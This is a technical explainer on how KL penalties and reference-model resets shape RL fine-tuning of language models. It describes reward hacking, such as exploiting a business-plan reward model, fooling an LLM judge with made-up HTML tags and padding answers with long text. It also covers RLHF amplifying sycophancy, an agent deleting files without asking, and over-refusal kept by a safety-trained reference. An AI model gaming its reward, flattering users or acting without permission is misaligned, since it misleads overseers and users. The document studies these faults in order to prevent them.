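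With a KL coefficient of 0.001, nearly all answers took the format of one code dataset, TinyGSM, within one pass through the problems. With a coefficient of 0.01, TinyGSM's format still dominated, but some answers in ordinary language remained. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same for both coefficients. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts declined late in training under the weaker penalty but held steady under the stronger one.

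The odds formula suggests how a tenfold change in the coefficient could have this effect. Suppose that the model solves 2 more problems in 100 when it uses one format rather than the other, and that training can shift the model between formats but cannot make either more accurate. The reward gap is then 0.02. A coefficient of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the better format by 7.4, so the model still uses the other format for a noticeable share of its answers. A coefficient of 0.001 multiplies the odds by 485 million.

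This is direct evidence that a stronger penalty can preserve behaviour from the starting model, but it comes from comparing only two coefficients on one small model. The preserved behaviour, a second format, did not need removing and was probably useful, given the results over 64 attempts. A harmful habit that made as little difference to the reward might survive in the same way, but the experiment did not include one.

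Training can also move a model to a less accurate answer format. When the researchers pretrained a model on TinyGSM and four copies of another code dataset, OpenMathInstruct1, 62% of its initial answers used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used TinyGSM's. PPO moved the model to TinyGSM's format, which was more accurate. With eight copies, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but PPO moved the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its final accuracy was lower. A behaviour's initial frequency and accuracy therefore do not fully determine whether it survives training.

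On fine-tuning in general, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the view that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of successful behaviours the base model already has. One piece of evidence is that trained models do better than their base models when given a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when given many. If training only changes relative likelihoods, a suppressed fault may also remain at low probability, though these comparisons counted successes, not faults.

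Stronger training can also weaken abilities worth keeping. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (2026), training a model toward one of two opposing positions made that position increasingly dominant by default and weakened the model's ability to follow the other. The paper treats extra training steps and a weaker anchor as two forms of the same pressure, but this result comes from tracking the model during training and does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

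### When the reward favours the fault

Weakening the anchor removes a fault only if the reward opposes it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, often fails this condition. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the closed form to calculate how training changes it. Let p be the share of the reference's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the same average over answers that correct the user. The share of agreeing answers changes by:

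p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here Z is the normalising sum in the closed form. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient.)

With a strong anchor, training changes the rate of sycophantic answers by roughly p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average reward between corrections and sycophantic answers, where p is the reference policy's rate of sycophancy and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. If corrections earn 1 point more on average and β = 10, sycophancy falls from 50% to 47.5%, but from 90% only to 89.1%.

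A weaker anchor gives the few highest-scoring answers more influence, which can turn a decrease in unwanted behaviour into an increase. Suppose half the reference's answers agree with the user. Every correction earns 1 point, 99% of agreeing answers earn 0, and the remaining 1% earn 5 because they are especially charming. Corrections average 1 point and agreeing answers 0.05. The optimal policy is sycophantic in 40% of cases at β = 2, 48% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.5, so lowering β to remove the reference's sycophancy would make it much worse.

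Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

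They then tested whether this difference predicted behaviour under best-of-n sampling. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Across all prompts, a model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it came from.

These results suggest that the reward is the cause. The researchers varied n, not the strength of a KL penalty in training, so the evidence about the anchor is indirect. It suggests that a stronger penalty would limit the increase on the first group of prompts but also slow the improvement on the second. A developer who wants to limit the increase without slowing the improvement has to change the reward.

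Their proposed change subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt:

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀)

If the formula gives a negative number, no correction is needed. In the example at β = 0.5, λ is 1.7 points. This deduction produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the original optimum among those no more sycophantic than the reference. It brings sycophancy back to the reference's level of 50%, and going lower would take a larger deduction. Both versions require a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and the researchers did not train a model with the correction.

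### Outputs too rare to correct

A fault can also become hard to remove once training has made it rare. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it, so it corrects rarer outputs less often.

When a policy chooses between one good and one bad answer, training with exact gradients and no penalty reduces a small probability p of the bad answer at a rate proportional to p². Each tenfold reduction therefore takes ten times as long as the one before. If going from 1% to 0.1% takes 1,000 steps, going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes 10,000. The optimal policy never gives the bad answer, but training approaches it very slowly.

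Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, observed a similar slowdown. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because the outputs were short, they could calculate the total probability of a list of bad words exactly. PPO and a simpler algorithm reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, and since neither used a KL penalty, an anchor cannot have caused the plateau.

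Their remedy, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-reward outputs that the first might still give, then lowers the first model's probability of giving them. In the two-token test, bad words became much rarer than under standard training, and average reward was almost the same.

The researchers repeated the comparison with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary prompts and prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the average objective and the frequency of bad answers, although in the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad answers were already rare. These runs did include a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.2 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. For each model, every method used the same coefficient, so the comparison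 shows the value of searching for rare faults but not how much the anchor helped to preserve them.

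## Should the reference stay fixed, move or be dropped?

Developers can often drop the KL penalty when a reliable program checks every answer, but they need some restraint when the reward comes from a learned model. Moving the reference lets a model keep learning under a strong penalty, but it removes any fixed limit on total drift. In some 2026 experiments, moving the reference also raised true reward more than a weaker penalty with a fixed reference could, and researchers only partly understand why.

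| Reference | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed original model | A restraint on total drift | Improvements that need large changes |
| Periodic reset to the current policy | Continued learning under a strong penalty | The restraint on total drift |
| Original and current policy together | Small steps and some restraint on total drift | A tighter hold on the original |
| None | Free learning, with no second model to run | All restraint except PPO-style clipping |

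### How resets weaken the anchor

In a reference reset, developers replace the reference with a copy of the current policy and continue training. If the reward stays the same and each round of training converges, the closed form for KL-penalised training gives the result of every round:

- Round 1: π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)
- Round 2: π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β)
- Round k: π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

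The last line is also the optimum of a single round with the original reference and coefficient β/k. In the business-plan example, where the reward model overrates a list of empty headings, one round at β = 2 gives this exploit a probability of 5%. Two rounds raise it to 20% and four to 85%, the same probabilities that β = 1 and β = 0.5 gave with a fixed reference. As the number of rounds grows, the exploit's probability approaches 100%.

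The equivalence is exact only for reverse KL. Using the k3 estimator in the loss gives, on average, the gradient of forward KL, and the exploit's probability is then 72% after two rounds at β = 2 but 70% after one round at β = 1.

### Resets reached a higher true reward

If the optimum were all that mattered, developers could choose a smaller β instead of resetting the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the "gold" reward. The researchers reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for each method. The table shows how often the gold model gave a higher reward to a trained model's summary than to the one in the dataset.

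| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before RL | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β worked as well as resetting the reference. The researchers also compared β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without them, two settings that should have the same optimum after five rounds. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in round i worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

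The researchers attribute the difference to flat regions of the reward model, where small changes to the policy barely change its reward. They assume that similar answers have similar true rewards, so a steep jump in proxy reward between two similar answers must be an error. Suppose that 10% of the pairs a policy samples are similar answers whose true rewards differ by at most 0.5 points, but whose proxy rewards differ by more than 3 points. The reward model's average loss in predicting preferences is then at least 0.02 above the lowest possible loss. A policy in a flatter region produces fewer such pairs.

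Measurements during training fit this account. After each reset, the reward and the size of the gradient both rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model's predictions for the policy's answers improved. The next round could therefore start where the reward model was more accurate. This would explain why longer rounds worked better, although they took more computing time.

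### Resets also change the route

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give another reason why two methods with the same optimum can perform differently. A single long round under a weak penalty may take far too long to reach that optimum.

Suppose a model gives an excellent answer, worth 1 point, 20% of the time, a decent answer, worth 0.9 points, 40% of the time, and a worthless answer otherwise. Its average reward is 0.56. With exact gradients and no penalty, training changes each answer's raw score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The product is 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088 for the excellent answer and 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.136 for the decent one. The decent answer's score rises faster because the model already gives that answer more often, widening its lead over the excellent one.

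Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can be extreme. In their worst-case example, the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but training makes that answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even though average reward rises throughout. A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to prevent the temporary drop.

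With resets, developers can use a strong penalty in every round, which keeps each target close to the current policy. If C is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the base model's probability of giving a best answer, then after k exact rounds the reward falls short of its maximum by at most:

(β/k) ln C

When the base model finds the best answer once in 100 attempts and β = 1, 47 rounds are enough to come within 0.1 points. The theorem for inexact rounds requires 53, and each must end within about 0.00000001 nats of its target, which nobody could verify for a language model. The practical support so far is a small simulation with exact gradients.

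This theory assumes the reward is correct. In the business-plan example, the answer with the highest reward is the exploit, so the theorem would guarantee convergence to it. Huang and colleagues' result can explain faster progress on the given reward, but not why resets produced more gold reward at a similar proxy reward.

### Penalising the gradient instead

If resets work by finding flat regions, developers could look for those regions directly. **Gradient regularisation** subtracts a penalty for steepness from the proxy reward and needs no reference model:

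E[r(x, y)] − γ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again on the same answers and compares the two gradients. In one setup this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which mattered little because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

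The researchers tested it with Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final answers against reference answers.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
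| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation had the highest win rate at every model size. Resets beat the fixed reference only for the smallest model, and by half a percentage point, so their large advantage in summarisation does not carry over to every task. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with two other reward models, resets came out ahead with the most accurate one, at 42.4% against 40.2% for gradient regularisation.

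The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, but a language model's actions are discrete tokens. If the reward model is wrong over a wide, flat region, the method might steer the policy into it. Unlike a KL penalty, the method also lets good behaviour drift if the reward doesn't measure it.

### Two references in one penalty

Developers can also penalise distance from the original model π₀ and the current policy π_t together. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, maximise:

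E[A(x, y)] − β[α KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t)]

A is the advantage, and α is the original model's share of the penalty. Inside the brackets, the two log-ratios combine:

α ln(π/π₀) + (1 − α) ln(π/π_t) = ln π − ln(π₀^α π_t^(1−α))

Up to a constant, this is a single KL penalty toward a weighted geometric mean of the two policies, rescaled to sum to 1. The closed form then gives the target:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α) exp(A(y)/β)

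Suppose the file-managing agent deletes files without asking in 1% of cases under the original policy and in 25% under the current one. With α = 0.5, the combined reference does so in 5.5% of cases, well below the ordinary average of 13%. With α = 0.1, which gives the original policy much less influence, it does so in 19%.

The formula also shows where repeated rounds lead. If the policy stops changing, π_t equals π*, and solving for it gives:

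π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(αβ))

In the long run, the double penalty therefore acts like a fixed anchor with coefficient αβ. With β = 2 and α = 0.5, the exploit in the business-plan example would settle at 20%, while resets would let it keep growing. If α is zero, the method resets the reference at every update and no longer limits the exploit's growth.

He and colleagues first added the double penalty to PPO and trained models to give helpful answers. The resulting Dual-PPO beat the original model in 88.4% of comparisons, against 80.9% for standard PPO, and beat standard PPO directly in 58.5%. Keeping PPO's clipping as well raised its win rates to 90.4% against the original model and 60.4% against standard PPO.

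They then built a simpler algorithm, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR). It samples answers from the current policy and fine-tunes the model on them, giving each answer this weight:

(π₀(y)/π_t(y))^α × exp(A(y)/β)

An answer counts for more if it scored well and for less if the model now gives it more often than the original model did. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the trained Qwen2-7B model to the original.

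| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

DAR's gain was large in summarisation and negligible in harmlessness. The double penalty alone cannot explain the gain, because a version that optimised the same objective with ordinary reinforcement learning was unstable and its reward collapsed.

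He et al. also report that DAR earns more reward at a given KL divergence, but they measured its divergence with the α-weighted mixture. If α is 0.1 and the policy has moved little since the last update, the measured divergence is about a tenth of the policy's divergence from the original model. The comparison therefore does not show that DAR stays closer to the original model than other methods.

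Lowering α, the weight on the original model, raised scores and lengthened answers. At α = 0 the model began to hack its reward by writing needlessly long text, and 8% of its answers never ended properly, so keeping α slightly above zero was evidently useful.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), the usual example of dropping the reference, keeps a clipped probability ratio in its objective but has no KL term. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason at great length, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty.

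There are three arguments for dropping the reference. First, when a program checks each answer against a known solution, there is no learned reward model to exploit. Second, a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and a penalty slows it down. Third, the reference takes computing time because, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, the frozen model has to process every sampled answer in full.

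NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) disputes the second argument, observing that it often concerns base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. The researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning, and trained it on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They found that a small penalty kept training stable and the model's answers varied.

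Their KL coefficient was only 0.0001. For a reward of 1 point, the closed form would let the odds of a rewarded answer grow by a factor of e^10,000, so the penalty barely restricts the optimum. They still found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss. Their use of the k3 estimator may be one reason. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.00001 and the reference gives 0.5, k3 is about 50,000, and that one token adds 5 points to the penalty.

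The researchers reset both the reference policy and the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients, whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. By the end of training, accuracy had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains do not measure the effect of the resets, because the researchers also changed the data, the reward and the length limit between stages. The second stage is better evidence because it kept the first stage's settings after a reset, and scores that had been falling began to improve again, though the fresh optimiser may have contributed.

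Zhang and colleagues update the reference at a fixed interval of steps or whenever the average KL per token passes a target. Because their reference is the policy that generated the answers, they can store its probabilities and need only one model in memory during updates. On AIME25, their best variant reached 52.1% with Qwen3-4B, against 47.4% for DAPO. They had also changed the clipping and corrected the gradient, and another of their variants did worse than DAPO on AIME24.

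Developers differ on whether to use a KL penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2025 technical reports for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without one, while Kimi K2 kept one for stability. Developers that keep the penalty may still reset the reference instead of anchoring to the original model. Huang and colleagues classify the training methods behind the Kimi models as implicit reference resets and cite DeepSeek's work as an example of explicit resets.

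### A reliable checker or a learned judge

The researchers compared the two kinds of reward directly in the gradient-regularisation experiments, training Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the final answer, and in the other a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded it with access to the correct solution. Both versions added small rewards for correct formatting. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

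| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. With the judge, the larger model lost almost all its ability when it trained without a penalty, and a KL penalty prevented this. Unpenalised models had learned to confuse the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The researchers did not tune the KL coefficient in these runs, so a better value might have narrowed the gap to gradient regularisation.

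A program is a reliable checker only if it tests everything developers care about. The LeetCode grader was a program, but it was still flawed. In NVIDIA's third training stage, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, and the researchers had to add a penalty for unfinished text.

Even an accurate check can distort training. On the MATH benchmark, a model trained without a penalty kept improving on the easiest problems after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

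### Which model should be the reference?

The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, but developers could instead use the pretrained model or one that has already had safety training. He and colleagues cite work that uses several references at once, or a model trained with DPO as the reference.

A pretrained model used as the reference preserves the widest range of behaviour, including rare skills and any oddities in its training text. The teacher that learned to say nothing used a pretrained model as its reference. A supervised model narrows the range to the style of its examples and also preserves their faults, such as frequent mentions of goblins. A safety-trained model makes harmful answers rarer but may also refuse harmless requests.

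Suppose these three models comply with a certain harmful request 60%, 20% and 1% of the time. These figures are invented, and the rest of the table follows from the closed form at β = 0.5.

| Reference | Reward ignores compliance | Complying earns 1 point more | The same, after three rounds with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 60% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Supervised | 20% | 65% | 99% |
| Safety-trained | 1% | 7% | 80% |

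The safety-trained reference limits the damage from a bad reward, but resetting it undoes most of that protection. The reference also preserves excessive caution. If it refuses a harmless medical question 10% of the time and answering earns only 0.1 points more than refusing, the optimal policy still refuses 8% of the time.

These figures hold only for prompts that training includes. To preserve a model's refusals while training it only on mathematics, developers would also have to compute the penalty on harmful requests.

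Developers who want both safety and breadth could penalise distance from two fixed models. The combined reference is then the geometric mean of the two, so a behaviour has to be fairly common in both models to remain common in the combination. If a supervised model does something harmful in 10% of cases and a safety-trained model does it once in a million, an equally weighted combination does it in about 0.03%. The combination suppresses useful skills in the same way if safety training has made them rare.
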